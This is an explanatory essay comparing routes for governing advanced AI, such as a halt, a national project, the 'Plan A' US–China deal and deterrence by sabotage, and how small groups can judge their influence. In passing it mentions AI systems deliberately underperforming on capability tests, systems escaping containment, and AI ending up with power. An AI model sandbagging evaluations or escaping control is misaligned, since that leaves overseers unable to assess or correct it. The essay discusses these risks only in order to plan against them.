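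Barnett and Scher favour a halt to advanced AI development, but they list "not a complete strategy" among its drawbacks. Someone would still have to work out how to make superintelligence safe, or how to live without it indefinitely. A halt would also delay the benefits of more advanced AI, including any help against pandemics or nuclear war.

### One dominant, well-controlled project

Barnett and Scher call their version of this route the US National Project and base it on earlier writing by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. In it, the US government takes charge of domestic AI development, perhaps in a single programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. It protects the systems and algorithms from theft, restricts exports of chips, and tries to reach superintelligence before anyone else. It then uses that lead to gain a decisive advantage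 over other countries and controls AI development worldwide.

Convergence discusses a more general end state called the "AI Leviathan", in which a well-controlled AI, or an agency equipped with one, has the power to enforce existential security. One country could create it alone, much as Russell wanted America to impose nuclear disarmament, or several countries could build it together to escape a dangerous rivalry. Bostrom thought help from a superintelligence would greatly improve their chances of designing an agency that served everyone who had a say in it.

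A halt is fragile because governments can break a treaty, but on this route an agency with superintelligence could presumably stop them. A single government could also begin without waiting for its rivals to agree.

However, the project fails disastrously if its first powerful system has the wrong goals. Convergence says that a Leviathan isn't worth building if the chance of wrong goals is greater than the chance that a halt would succeed without one. But if the two routes were otherwise equal, people should compare the chance of wrong goals with the chance that a halt fails. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the system has the wrong goals and a 20% chance that a halt succeeds. Under Convergence's rule, people would reject the Leviathan, even though it would work 70% of the time and the halt only 20%.

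A halt and a Leviathan differ in other ways. A well-controlled Leviathan needs decent controllers, and if the chance of that is also 70%, its overall chance of success drops to 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. A failed halt may leave time to try something else, whereas nobody could correct a misaligned Leviathan. If humans keep a way to overrule it, as the writer Samuel Hammond suggests, malicious people can try to seize that power.

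A national project also has practical problems. It needs to know how far ahead it is, but AI systems may deliberately underperform on tests, and their abilities may outgrow the tests. Other countries may attack or sabotage the project before it finishes. MIRI adds that even a US victory wouldn't last, because the AI systems would end up with the power. That argument assumes nobody has solved alignment by then. If the project had solved it, the main danger would come from the people in charge.

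### Cooperative development

Under cooperative development, companies keep building more capable AI, but governments agree on rules that limit the pace to what safety research can support. Careful developers stay ahead of reckless ones, and their systems help protect everyone else. The mildest versions rely on safety tests and reporting requirements. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for its earlier scenario *AI 2027*, proposes a more ambitious version in *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. In its "Plan A", the United States and China make a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation rather than a prediction.

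The blogger Scott Alexander contributed some of the writing. His *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains the steps:

1. The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. Few companies design or make them, and nearly all of those companies are in the two countries or in places that depend on them.
2. The two governments trace existing chips through sales records and the enormous power use of data centres. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5%.
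3. They move the chips to licensed data centres, where each side's inspectors can see what the other is doing. The monitoring technology would take a year or two to get ready.
4. From the early 2030s, companies train more capable systems below a ceiling that both governments raise together.
5. In the mid-2030s, development pauses at roughly the level of the greatest human experts. Billions of these systems work on alignment inside data centres designed so that they can't escape.
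6. Around 2040, once people are very sure that the systems are aligned, governments give them the final say over dangers such as nuclear weapons, and the AIs go on to develop superintelligence.

Alexander argues that neither government would have to trust the other, because inspections would soon catch any cheating large enough to matter. China is behind, so it might welcome an enforced tie. Ordinary people wouldn't have to wait for most of the benefits. Rodriguez and Cox, who introduced an interview about the plan for 80,000 Hours, note that even with the slowdown, only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s in this scenario. Every citizen also receives a generous payment.

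The plan's supporters give several reasons for not going slower. Arms-control agreements tend to collapse. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear arsenals, was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Alexander reports an estimate that a cheating government would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from the hidden 1.5% of chips. Chips and algorithms will also keep improving, until someone could build dangerous AI with a set of equipment too small to detect.

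The deal would have to cover far more than data centres. In Alexander's example, the US economy grows by 150% a year and China's by 100%. After ten years, the US economy would be about nine times as large relative to China's as it was at the start ((2.5 ÷ 2)¹⁰). China could hardly ignore that, so the plan confines AI-driven growth to special zones that all parties can monitor. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that private companies would keep their AI. He argued that if politicians believed superintelligence was coming and the public disliked the companies, a government takeover would be the obvious move.

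Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* describes a more basic danger. If the deal breaks down after years of restraint, the race that follows will be much faster than one that started without a deal, because far more computing power will be available. Whether the deal is still worth making depends partly on the risk of catastrophe without one, for which Forethought contrasts estimates of 10% and 99%. The other probabilities here are invented for illustration. If the risk is 10% without a deal, 3% if a deal holds, and 50% if it collapses, the deal reduces the risk only if its chance of collapse is below about 15%. If the risk without a deal is 99%, a deal with a 98% chance of collapse would be slightly better than none, even if collapse made catastrophe certain and a lasting deal still left a 20% risk. The AI Futures Project's answer to the danger of collapse is "mutually assured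 compute destruction", an arrangement in which a country that broke the deal would expect to lose its computing power.

*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Nate Soares of MIRI calling the plan the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen. But Soares has a different objection, which is that he expects people who work on alignment with AI help to reach wrong answers and carry on anyway. He thinks Plan A's best hope is to produce evidence alarming enough to persuade leaders to shut development down.

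### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, coined the term defensive acceleration for a strategy that extends the older idea of differential technological development, one of the topics on Muehlhauser's 2012 list. Governments would fund work on computer security, protection against pandemics and AI safety, reward companies that did the same, and perhaps ban technologies that mainly help attackers. If defence stayed ahead indefinitely, the result would pass Convergence's test of security. It would also keep options open, since people could still develop a dangerous technology once they had protection against it.

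This route doesn't require one government to dominate the world, and countries can start on parts of it without a treaty. A new vaccine platform is useful even if superintelligence never arrives. Unlike a nuclear bomb, which can't shoot down another bomb already on its way, an AI system could defend against another AI by finding and repairing the flaw it was about to exploit.

Relying on defence works only if defence is possible and arrives in time. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic because biological weapons look much easier to make than to defend against. A defender often has to persuade millions of people to install or accept a protection, while an attacker needs only one gap. It can be hard to tell in advance whether a technology will favour attack or defence, and companies that follow profits have no particular reason to build defensive technology first. The hardest case is a misaligned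 superintelligence, because if nobody can align such a system, it isn't clear what would make the defensive AI trustworthy.

Convergence concludes that defensive acceleration might work better as a complement to another route, such as a halt, than alone. If defensive acceleration succeeds only when governments hold back dangerous AI, it needs much of the international agreement it seemed to make unnecessary.

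### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Barnett and Scher also describe a world in which countries keep AI development slow by threatening to sabotage one another's projects. A government watches for rivals approaching dangerous capabilities and warns them to stop. If a rival carries on, the government can use cyberattacks, corrupt the rival's AI models or, as a last resort, destroy its data centres and chip supplies. Hendrycks and colleagues call a similar arrangement "mutual assured AI malfunction", a name that recalls the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

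This arrangement requires much less goodwill between governments than a treaty does, because they only have to fear that a rival will gain a decisive advantage or lose control of its AI. Countries could make it more stable by agreeing in advance which capabilities are off limits, allowing some monitoring, and placing data centres far from cities.

This route depends on each country being able to see its rivals' projects clearly and disrupt them. Both are probably possible while training needs huge, conspicuous data centres, but it may not always need them. Barnett and Scher point out that security has to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing the AI, yet weak enough for foreign governments to spy on projects and disrupt them.

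An attack on a data centre could escalate into the kind of war the threats were meant to prevent. A country might also keep developing AI for profit, with no military aim, until it lost control of the AI. Like nuclear deterrence, the arrangement depends on leaders judging one another correctly year after year, so it probably wouldn't meet Convergence's standard of security. It could still give countries more time, and Barnett and Scher are interested in whether those that tire of threatening one another would move on to an agreement with inspections.

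### How the maps compare

Sources differ on the number of routes. Convergence describes three theories of victory without choosing between them. Barnett and Scher describe four scenarios and choose a halt. Martin and co-authors compare three strategies in a 2024 analysis, which Barnett and Scher name as one of the earlier works most similar to theirs. *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, an Institute for AI Policy and Strategy report by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues, lists nine visions. *Strategic Perspectives on Transformative AI Governance* introduces fifteen perspectives, each with its own theory of victory.

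The AI Futures Project lists four alternatives to Plan A. In Plan B, the United States sabotages other countries' AI projects to gain time. In Plan C, the leading developer uses its lead to make AI safer. Plan D is a simple race. Plan S is a complete shutdown, which the project is sympathetic to but considers unstable and hard to win support for. Several of these sets of proposals describe similar routes, though they match only roughly.

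| Route | Convergence | Martin and co-authors | Barnett and Scher | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | AI moratorium | Global Moratorium | Off Switch and Halt | Plan S |
| Dominant project | AI Leviathan | Strategic Advantage | US National Project | Closest to Plan C |
| Cooperative development | None | Cooperative Development | None | Plan A |
| Defensive acceleration | Defensive acceleration | Part of Cooperative Development | Discussed under Light-Touch | Small part of Plan A |
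| Threat of sabotage | None | None | Threat of Sabotage | Plan B, and a safeguard in Plan A |
| Little regulation | None | None | Light-Touch | Plan D |

Barnett and Scher rate each scenario for the four dangers that they want to avoid:

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
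| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

These ratings are the two authors' judgements. They list "difficult to implement" as a separate drawback of a halt, so the halt's ratings don't forecast what would happen if a group campaigned for one. The ratings also leave room for interpretation, because a route's safety can depend on what the world tried before it. The table gives a halt a middling risk of lock-in, but MIRI's later summary calls that risk relatively low if countries build the off switch together. The summary considers the risk more severe if a halt follows a national project, since one government would then already hold overwhelming power.

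Martin and co-authors ask when each of the three strategies would be best, assuming that all three are feasible. They vary the difficulty of alignment and the timeline, meaning how soon AI can do any economically or scientifically important job that a person could do remotely. If AI is more than twenty years away, they favour cooperative development, because ordinary regulation and safety research have time to work. If it is less than five years away and alignment is fairly easy, a national lead looks more attractive. If time is short and alignment is very hard, they favour a moratorium, because winning the race hardly matters if nobody can control the resulting AI.

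They also consider a moratorium the hardest of the three to bring about. A moratorium looks most necessary when powerful AI is close, which is when governments have the least time to negotiate one. A group that waited for proof of short timelines before preparing an off switch might get that proof too late to act on it.

Delaney and colleagues distinguish their nine visions by how far governments get involved, how centralised AI development becomes, and how countries deal with one another. They rate each vision for feasibility and its effect on the risks of AI takeover, war and concentrated power, and call the ratings subjective. They also identify factual questions that divide supporters of different visions. One is how quickly AI will progress. Slow progress gives regulators time to learn from mistakes, while a sudden jump could give one developer an advantage that nobody else can match.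 Another is how much AI will change the balance of power between countries. If it changes little, a government has less reason to risk war over another country's data centres.

The route a group favours affects what it should want from governments. A larger US lead over China helps a project that aims for American dominance but is worth much less to people who want to preserve an international balance of power. Some policy aims, such as better security at AI companies, suit nearly every route.

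### What defenders of racing and light regulation reply

Supporters of a national lead doubt that anyone can slow AI safely. They argue that if the United States holds back and China doesn't, China could gain a dangerous strategic advantage. One common objection that thezvi collected is that America and China would never agree to a deal like Plan A. One critic complained that the scenario didn't take seriously that many Americans see foreign authoritarianism as the real existential threat.

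Inspections can answer part of this objection, since people can test whether monitoring equipment detects cheating before a treaty relies on it. But inspections can't settle whether a superintelligence under a hostile government would be worse than one under nobody's control. People who think alignment is easy will worry mainly about who builds superintelligence first. Many at MIRI think alignment is close to impossible with present methods, so to them the winner's nationality makes no difference.

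People who favour light regulation mostly dispute the premises. The journalist Timothy B. Lee found Plan A so implausible that he didn't know where to start. He sees a wide gap between people who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and people like him who don't. Some others expect companies to solve alignment because customers want AI that does what they ask, and some regard strict controls on computing as a step towards authoritarian government. Thezvi thinks these critics are wrong about superintelligence, but agrees that anyone who doesn't expect it soon should oppose Plan A and say so.

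Even supporters of a slowdown take the economic case against it seriously. Alexander writes that attempts to prevent technological progress have historically been among the worst bets, leading to avoidable poverty and death. He answers that Plan A would still bring faster growth than most optimists expect, but this is true only if AI is as powerful as he thinks. If its benefits are modest, the restrictions might do more harm than good.

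Another proposal is to spread AI widely, so that no government or company can use it to dominate everyone else. Barnett and Scher's table partly supports this, since it rates the risk of lock-in as lower under light regulation than under a national project. They object that anyone could then misuse highly capable open models, for instance to make biological weapons. Plan A also aims to reduce secrecy. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* lists "total research transparency" among the plan's principles, and the OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak praised the plan for spreading information and access beyond a few laboratories and governments.

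MIRI hopes that people who disagree about superintelligence can at least agree that humanity should be able to stop a dangerous technology if it chooses to. A defender of light regulation could reasonably reply that equipment that lets governments shut down any large AI project also gives them great power over everyone who depends on AI, and that they may use this power for reasons unrelated to safety.

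## Which futures can a small group influence?

How likely a future is, how good it would be, and how much a group can change within it are separate questions, but people easily confuse them. A group can conclude that a halt is the best route to safety but have no means of bringing one about. It can also spend years preparing for the most likely future and make no difference, because companies and governments were already handling the problem. Someone who says "alignment will probably be easy, so let's plan for that" has estimated how likely that future is but given no reason to think the plan would help.

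### Probability, leverage and stakes

For each scenario, let p be its probability and v what is at stake in it, meaning the difference in value between a good outcome and a bad one. Let d be the change that a project would make to the chance of a good outcome if the scenario came about. For a fixed amount of work, d measures the group's leverage. Then:

value of a project = sum over scenarios of p × d × v

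Suppose the ten-person example group is choosing between two projects. It could comment on companies' safety policies, which would help a little if ordinary regulation continues. Or it could draft treaty clauses, which would help only if governments suddenly wanted a treaty and few people had prepared one. The stakes are equal, so v does not affect the comparison.

| Scenario | p | d | p × d |
|---|---|---|---|
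| Ordinary regulation continues | 0.6 | 1 in a million | 0.6 in a million |
| Governments suddenly want a treaty | 0.1 | 10 in a million | 1 in a million |

The treaty project is worth more, although its scenario is only a sixth as likely. It would remain worth more unless the probability of that scenario fell below 6%. However, the formula adds up a project's effects across all scenarios. If the comments on safety policies would also raise the chance of a good outcome by 5 in a million in the treaty scenario, their total would rise to 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 in a million, which is more than the treaty project's total.

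The change can also be negative. A warning to ministers might do a little good in the likely scenario, but start an arms race in the unlikely one and lower the chance of a good outcome there by 10 in a million. The warning's total would then be 0.6 − 1, or a loss of 0.4 in a million, even though it would most likely help.

The formula assumes that the project doesn't change how likely each scenario is, but a campaign for a treaty is meant to make scenarios with a treaty more likely. The easiest remedy is to define scenarios by facts the group can't affect, such as how hard alignment is, and to count a treaty as part of the outcome.

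A small group may have little influence even when the stakes are high. If alignment is so hard that nobody could solve it in time, and no government would agree to stop, d is close to zero even though everything is at stake. It is also small if companies would solve the problem without help. *Strategic implications of AI scenarios*, a post on the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) blog, argues that the value of technical safety research depends largely on how much of it other people will do anyway. If AI spreads gradually through industry, its failures will cost companies money, and customers or regulators will demand repairs. A small nonprofit's research would then add little to the work large companies funded, unless it chose questions they ignored.

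The CLR post also calls the arrival of the first advanced AI a possible "event horizon" for influence. What happens afterwards will depend mainly on systems far more capable than people, so a group today can hardly expect to shape a second generation of AI directly. This is an argument rather than a finding, and the post expresses low confidence about how AI will develop.

### The comfortable but improbable world

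The formula can justify preparing for an unlikely scenario, but a careless group can use it to justify almost anything. For example, a group's treaty specialists might assume that superintelligence is at least ten years away, that the United States and China both want a deal, that inspectors can detect cheating, that companies will obey, and that the public will stay interested. They make each assumption because the project would be pointless without it. If each is 50% likely and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. To match a project that works equally well in every world, theirs would need 32 times as much leverage in the world where all five are true. After a year of planning, the staff may have forgotten that their project depends on a 3% chance.

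Leverage is also the easiest of the three numbers to inflate. Outsiders can compare a group's probabilities with other people's forecasts, but there is no record to check a claim that a project would improve the odds by 10 in a million, and the people who make such a claim usually want to do the project. If the true figure in the table were 5 in a million, the treaty project would drop to 0.5 and lose the comparison.

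A group can protect itself somewhat by writing down its assumptions and their joint probability before it estimates its leverage. It should also work out what the project would do in the most likely scenario. Preparing for an improbable scenario is easier to defend if the work would merely be useless in other scenarios than if it would do damage in them.

### How large the effect might be

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney (2023) gathers estimates of how much $1 million could change humanity's chance of survival. His most cautious estimate assumes the money would employ ten people for a year. They would work 20,000 hours, out of about 10¹⁶ that humanity will work over the next thousand years. If all 10¹⁶ hours together could change the chance of survival by one percentage point, and every hour counted equally, $1 million would change it by 2 in 100 trillion.

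Tarsney also cites an estimate that $100 billion could lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. If the first million dollars does at least as much as the average million, it would lower the risk by at least 1 in 10 million, which is five million times the cautious figure.

The example group spends $3 million a year. Scaled to that budget, the two estimates give an effect between 6 in 100 trillion and 3 in 10 million, so the invented figures in the table above were generous. Tarsney warns against taking any of these numbers very seriously. The estimates are averages over broad kinds of spending, and a group with an unusual skill or opportunity might do far better. But a group that claims to have improved humanity's odds by 1% should be able to explain how it had an effect more than 30,000 times larger than even the higher estimate.

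### From a paper to a changed outcome

A small research group influences the future mostly through new concepts, technical results, trained people, advice to officials and companies, and public opinion. In every case, other people have to take several further steps before anything changes.

A new concept has an effect only if someone adopts it, remembers it when it becomes relevant, and is in a position to act. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) gives an example. In 1932 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read *The World Set Free*, H. G. Wells's 1913 novel about atomic weapons. A year later Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which each split atom sets off others, and kept it secret. He later wrote that he knew what it would mean because he had read Wells. Wells's idea had taken twenty years to reach a reader who could use it, and Wells could not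 choose who that reader would be.

A technical result can influence the future only if the people who build the systems hear of it, believe it, and can use it without too much expense or effort. In February 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two physicists in exile in Britain, calculated that a bomb would need only a pound or two of a rare form of uranium. An earlier published estimate was at least 13 tons. Their memorandum started the British atomic programme, which sent its findings to the United States. The calculation was correct and hugely important, but Ord recounts that the head of the American uranium committee filed the report without showing it to the scientists. The work got moving there only after Mark Oliphant flew over from Britain months later to find out why nobody had replied, and he and the physicist Ernest Lawrence pushed for it.

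Training people takes longer to have an effect. A researcher who learns to test AI systems for dangerous behaviour can influence whether a system is released only if they get a job where that decision is made, still care about the danger by then, and have enough authority to be heard. Their skills may instead help an employer release a more capable system sooner.

Advice can fail at several points. Suppose there is a 1 in 5 chance that the right official reads a briefing, a 1 in 4 chance that the official acts on it, a 1 in 2 chance that the proposal survives negotiation, and a 4 in 5 chance that companies comply. The chance that all four happen is 2%, and the resulting rule must still prevent an accident that would otherwise have occurred. Even persuading a head of state to act may not be enough. Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt in 1939 that atomic bombs might be possible,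 and he set up the uranium committee. But the American programme spent only $15 million over the next three years, compared with $1.8 billion over the three years after that.

Public opinion affects outcomes if people stay concerned long enough to pressure officials, and if the officials respond with a measure that addresses the danger. A frightened public may instead be satisfied with a popular law that doesn't address the danger.

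### Szilard's attempt at secrecy

Szilard is the favourite example of someone who foresaw a dangerous technology and acted early. In 2015 MIRI published Katja Grace's long study of his efforts. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises her conclusions, with a warning that nobody had vetted them separately.

Szilard patented the chain reaction in 1934. Grace couldn't establish whether he wanted the patent to hide the idea or to alert the military, but it did neither. When physicists announced in January 1939 that uranium atoms could split, he realised that others would soon think of a chain reaction. He meant to warn them to keep quiet, but a bad cold delayed him. According to Ord, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer all had the idea within about a week of one another. Fermi wanted to publish, but gave way when Szilard and Edward Teller outvoted him. Joliot-Curie's team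 in Paris refused and published in March and April. By the end of April, the German war office had a secret nuclear project.

Szilard had more success in America. He persuaded Fermi not to publish a finding that graphite would work well in a reactor, and Louis Turner to hold back a paper on plutonium. German scientists measured graphite wrongly and relied instead on heavy water from a plant that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Whether Fermi's paper would have corrected the German mistake is conjecture. Ord mentions a reason for doubt: Soviet physicists did publish accurate measurements, and the Germans seem not to have noticed.

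Secrecy also revealed information. In 1940 Soviet scientists noticed that the names of well-known physicists had vanished from the journals, and guessed that America was working on a bomb. In August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government released a report on the project. It deleted one sentence from the second edition, and the Soviets compared the two versions and learned which reactor problem the Americans wanted to hide.

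MIRI's summary concludes that Szilard probably slowed the German project in expectation, though this may not have mattered because the project fell far behind for other reasons. The American and British effort to beat Germany helped the Soviet Union get a bomb sooner, because Soviet spies copied so much of the work. Ord credits the atomic scientists with real foresight and some notable successes, "but not obviously creating good effects overall".

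This history can make individuals look more powerful than they are. Ord lists about twenty people who may have changed the course of the bomb's development, but says the list is biased towards those who turned out to matter. It omits people who wrote equally thoughtful memoranda and got no answer. Most of the people on it were also leading scientists, senior managers, heads of government or spies with access to secrets, and the example group's staff hold no such positions.

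### Asilomar

Biologists tried a more open approach in the 1970s, when they learned to combine DNA from different organisms. They feared they might create new pathogens, such as gut bacteria that cause cancer. In 1974 a committee of prominent scientists asked colleagues to suspend some experiments, and everyone complied. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety rules, which the US National Institutes of Health made a condition of funding. Companies followed the rules voluntarily.

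Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, separates success at these intermediate goals from success at preventing harm. The conference achieved nearly everything it set out to do, but the dangers turned out to be almost non-existent. A small chance of disaster can justify precautions, so this alone doesn't make the conference a mistake, and experts still disagree about whether the scientists should have known better. In the formula's terms, p may have been low while v was very high.

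Nobody knows how well the rules would have worked if the danger had been real. Grace uses an example to show that an improvement can sound large but achieve little. Suppose a lab lets a dangerous organism escape about once a month, and better procedures halve the chance of an escape. The procedures halve the harm if the organism causes a brief stomach ache, but if one escape would destroy civilisation, they only delay that by about a month.

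The clearest benefit was an improvement in general lab safety, which had become poor as people from other fields took up the work without training in handling microbes. But David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told Grace that concern about engineered organisms probably drew attention away from natural ones, which are still more effective as biological weapons. The conference may also have headed off government regulation, as the scientists wanted, though it is unclear whether the public benefited.

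Asilomar is weaker evidence that a small outside group can influence the future than it first appears. The people who called for restraint were leaders in the field and could stop their own experiments, and their main funder enforced the rules. They were also responding to experiments that were already planned. Grace found little sign that anyone at the conference was trying to prevent dangers more than fifteen years away.

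### Recent influence on AI

Examples of influence on AI are easier to find than examples of influence on AI risk. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. Elon Musk recommended it that August and gave $10 million for AI safety research the following January. Sam Altman praised it on his blog in February 2015, and that December he and Musk founded OpenAI with several others. The book reached people who could act on it, but how much it changed their actions is harder to say, because Musk was already worried about AI and had invested in the AI company DeepMind before the book appeared. If it did help bring about OpenAI, it may have helped start the kind of race that Bostrom feared.

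DeepMind's early funding is another possible case of harm. Its co-founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke at the Singularity Institute's 2010 summit, and Hassabis has described using it to meet Peter Thiel, a major donor to the Institute. Thiel became one of DeepMind's first backers. Altman wrote in 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Institute, had helped DeepMind get funded and had done more than anyone to accelerate the field. The meeting and the investment are well documented, but Altman's verdict is the opinion of a rival company's head. Founders that talented might have found the money elsewhere, perhaps a year later, but they might then not have met people who took the dangers seriously, and nobody can know what DeepMind would have become in that case.

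In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers signed it, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The following month the British government announced a summit on AI safety, which it held in November. The statement made it harder to dismiss the fear of extinction from AI as a fringe view. But the release of ChatGPT six months earlier had already put AI in the news every day, so the summit can't be credited to the statement alone.

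Influence on legislation is better documented. In September 2025 California's governor signed SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Three advocacy groups, Encode AI, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, sponsored the bill. In California this means they formally backed it and worked with the legislator who introduced it, so they clearly played a part. But the governor had vetoed a stronger bill the year before and then asked a panel of academics for advice, which also shaped the new law. Even if the groups deserve most of the credit for SB 53, the law is an intermediate success, like Asilomar's rules. It reduces risk only if companies behave differently because of it, or if someone uses the reports to prevent something worse.

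### Do the effects last?

Even if a group improves the world's prospects, the benefit might not last. The philosopher G. E. Moore thought in 1903 that no rational person would rely on a forecast more than a few centuries ahead. Philip Tetlock reported that the accuracy of expert political predictions fell towards chance much sooner, about five years out. Tarsney replies that Tetlock's data show the experts still doing significantly better than chance, though he knows of no collection of forecasts that covers a long enough period to test accuracy over a century.

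He models the problem as a yearly chance, r, that some event cancels the difference a project made. For example, a group might prevent one catastrophe, but another might wipe out civilisation later. The difference lasts 1/r years on average, which is a hundred years if r is 1% and a thousand if it is 0.1%. If civilisation stays the same size, the project's value is proportional to how long the difference lasts. If civilisation spreads through space at a constant speed, the volume it occupies grows with the cube of time, so the distant future matters much more. In a simplified version of that model, the project's value is proportional to 1/r⁴, so halving r makes the project sixteen times as valuable.

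Tarsney compares spending $1 million on survival with spending it on vitamin A supplements, which he estimates would save 333 lives. With his cautious figure for the effect on survival, and if civilisation spreads at a tenth of the speed of light, survival work does more good when r, the yearly chance that a later event cancels the difference it made, is below about 0.0135%. At that rate, the difference would last about 7,400 years on average. The astronomer Martin Rees gave humanity a 50% chance of surviving this century, which corresponds to a yearly risk of about 0.7%. If that risk continued indefinitely, r would be about fifty times too high. Under these assumptions, the case for survival work depends on the world later becoming much safer.

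Tarsney concludes that the case for work on the long-run future looks strong to someone who simply maximises expected value, but that on some reasonable views of the facts it depends on tiny probabilities of astronomical payoffs. Many people won't accept a gamble of that kind.

A group may not need to gamble on the distant future if its leverage is near the top of the range. An effect of 3 in 10 million, multiplied by the eight billion people alive now, is equivalent to saving about 2,400 lives. The example group's $3 million would save about 1,000 lives if spent on vitamin A supplements. At the bottom of the range, the group's work would save the equivalent of only 0.0005 of a life for the same sum, so the case for it would depend on the distant future. A group may therefore want to ask first whether a project does enough good within a few decades.

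*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) treats fading differently, assuming a constant yearly chance that the world will change so much that past trends no longer help anyone judge a policy, as after a nuclear war. It counts future people as much as present ones but gives predictions less weight the further ahead they look. At an invented rate of 2% a year, an effect expected in fifty years would get 36% of its full weight, and one expected in a century 13%. This discount seems right for a project that depends on particular laws or companies surviving. It suits the prevention of extinction less well, because people would still be better off alive after the old trends end.

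### Clueless about consequences

A deeper problem is that we may be unable to tell whether an act does more good than harm. Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), imagines stopping to help an old lady across the road. The delay slightly changes when the helper and the lady meet other people, which changes those people's days too. Somebody will conceive a child at a different moment, so a different child will be born, whose whole life will have consequences. These effects could easily outweigh the benefit of the help.

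Greaves points out that the number of lives an action changes grows with each generation, so its effects don't shrink over time. She also rejects the idea that good and bad effects will cancel out. If each effect is equally likely to be one unit of good or one unit of harm, the total's expected distance from zero grows from about 8 units after a hundred effects to about 80 after ten thousand.

Greaves answers that people can still choose sensibly. Helping the old lady might lead to the birth of a tyrant, but so might walking past, and nobody has any reason to think one more likely than the other. The unforeseeable effects therefore cancel out in expected value, and the choice depends on the foreseeable benefit. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* disputes this, arguing that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that the problem is worse than she believes.

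By Greaves's own account, the answer doesn't cover what she calls complex cluelessness, where there are real reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Much work on AI looks like this. Research that makes AI systems easier to control could prevent a catastrophe, but it could also make them more profitable and bring dangerous systems sooner. Those effects don't cancel just because nobody knows which is larger, so the group doesn't know whether d in the formula is positive or negative.

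Declining to act also has distant consequences, so it isn't a safe default. A group can prefer projects whose likely harms would show up early enough for it to stop. If officials misused an incident-reporting procedure, the misuse would probably become apparent within a few years. An introduction between a founder and an investor gives no such warning, and people still disagree about the one made for DeepMind more than fifteen years ago.

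## How can a group plan when it does not know which scenario will come?

To multiply probability, leverage and stakes, a group needs a probability for each scenario, and nobody has a good record of estimating these for AI. Convergence Analysis reviewed the evidence, including a large survey of AI researchers led by Katja Grace. The survey answers varied so much that many must be far from the truth, and they shifted with the wording of the questions. Forecasters usually start from a base rate, meaning how often similar things have happened before, but superintelligence has no earlier cases to count.

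One analysis of a tournament run by Metaculus found that its forecasts about AI narrowly beat chance. A more favourable analysis of other Metaculus questions still concluded that AI is harder to predict than many other subjects. On yes-or-no questions, the forecasts had a Brier score of 0.207. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Someone who gave 70% to one answer on every question and was right 70% of the time would score 0.21.

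Debate hasn't helped much either. The Forecasting Research Institute brought specialists together with superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting contests. After months of argument, the two groups still disagreed about the risk of extinction from AI. Tetlock's results for political experts are another reason not to rely on forecasts more than a few years ahead. These findings are a reason to look for plans that don't depend on one forecast, though they don't show that every future is equally likely.

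### From parameters to scenarios

Scenario planning is a family of methods for testing plans against several plausible futures. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, trace it to Herman Kahn at the RAND Corporation in the 1960s. They say Shell used it to come through the 1973 oil crisis much better than other oil companies. One success is weak evidence that the method works, because people rarely write case studies about companies that prepared for the wrong shock.

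The ten-person example group could go about it like this:

1. It chooses strategic parameters, the uncertain facts that would change its plan. It might pick the difficulty of alignment (easy or hard), the arrival of superintelligence (within five years or later), and who runs the leading project (companies, one government or an international body).
2. It combines every value of each parameter with every value of the others, which gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 scenarios.
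3. It discards combinations that can't happen. If the staff judge that governments couldn't set up an international body within five years, two scenarios go and ten remain.
4. It tests each plan in all ten, asking what the plan would achieve there and whether it could do harm.

Convergence Analysis points out that one organisation can sometimes change a feature of the world that another must treat as fixed. A foreign ministry may be able to negotiate international safety standards, whereas a nonprofit mostly has to plan around what the ministry does. Two groups can therefore need different parameters even if they agree on all the facts.

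A group that skips the second step and considers each parameter alone can miss how parameters interact. Hua and Belfield mostly considered parameters alone when they studied whether European competition law would still work as AI develops, because their parameters gave 486 combinations. Taken alone, a later arrival of human-level AI looks safer than an earlier one. But in a hypothetical case that Convergence offers, alignment turns out to be easy, and people might prefer AI to come early because they would get its benefits sooner.

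### Millions of combinations

Ten parameters with five values each would give 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625 scenarios. At one minute per scenario, a researcher would need about 81 years of full-time work to check a single plan. Convergence puts the practical limit for this kind of reasoning at around four to six parameters, depending on how many values each can take.

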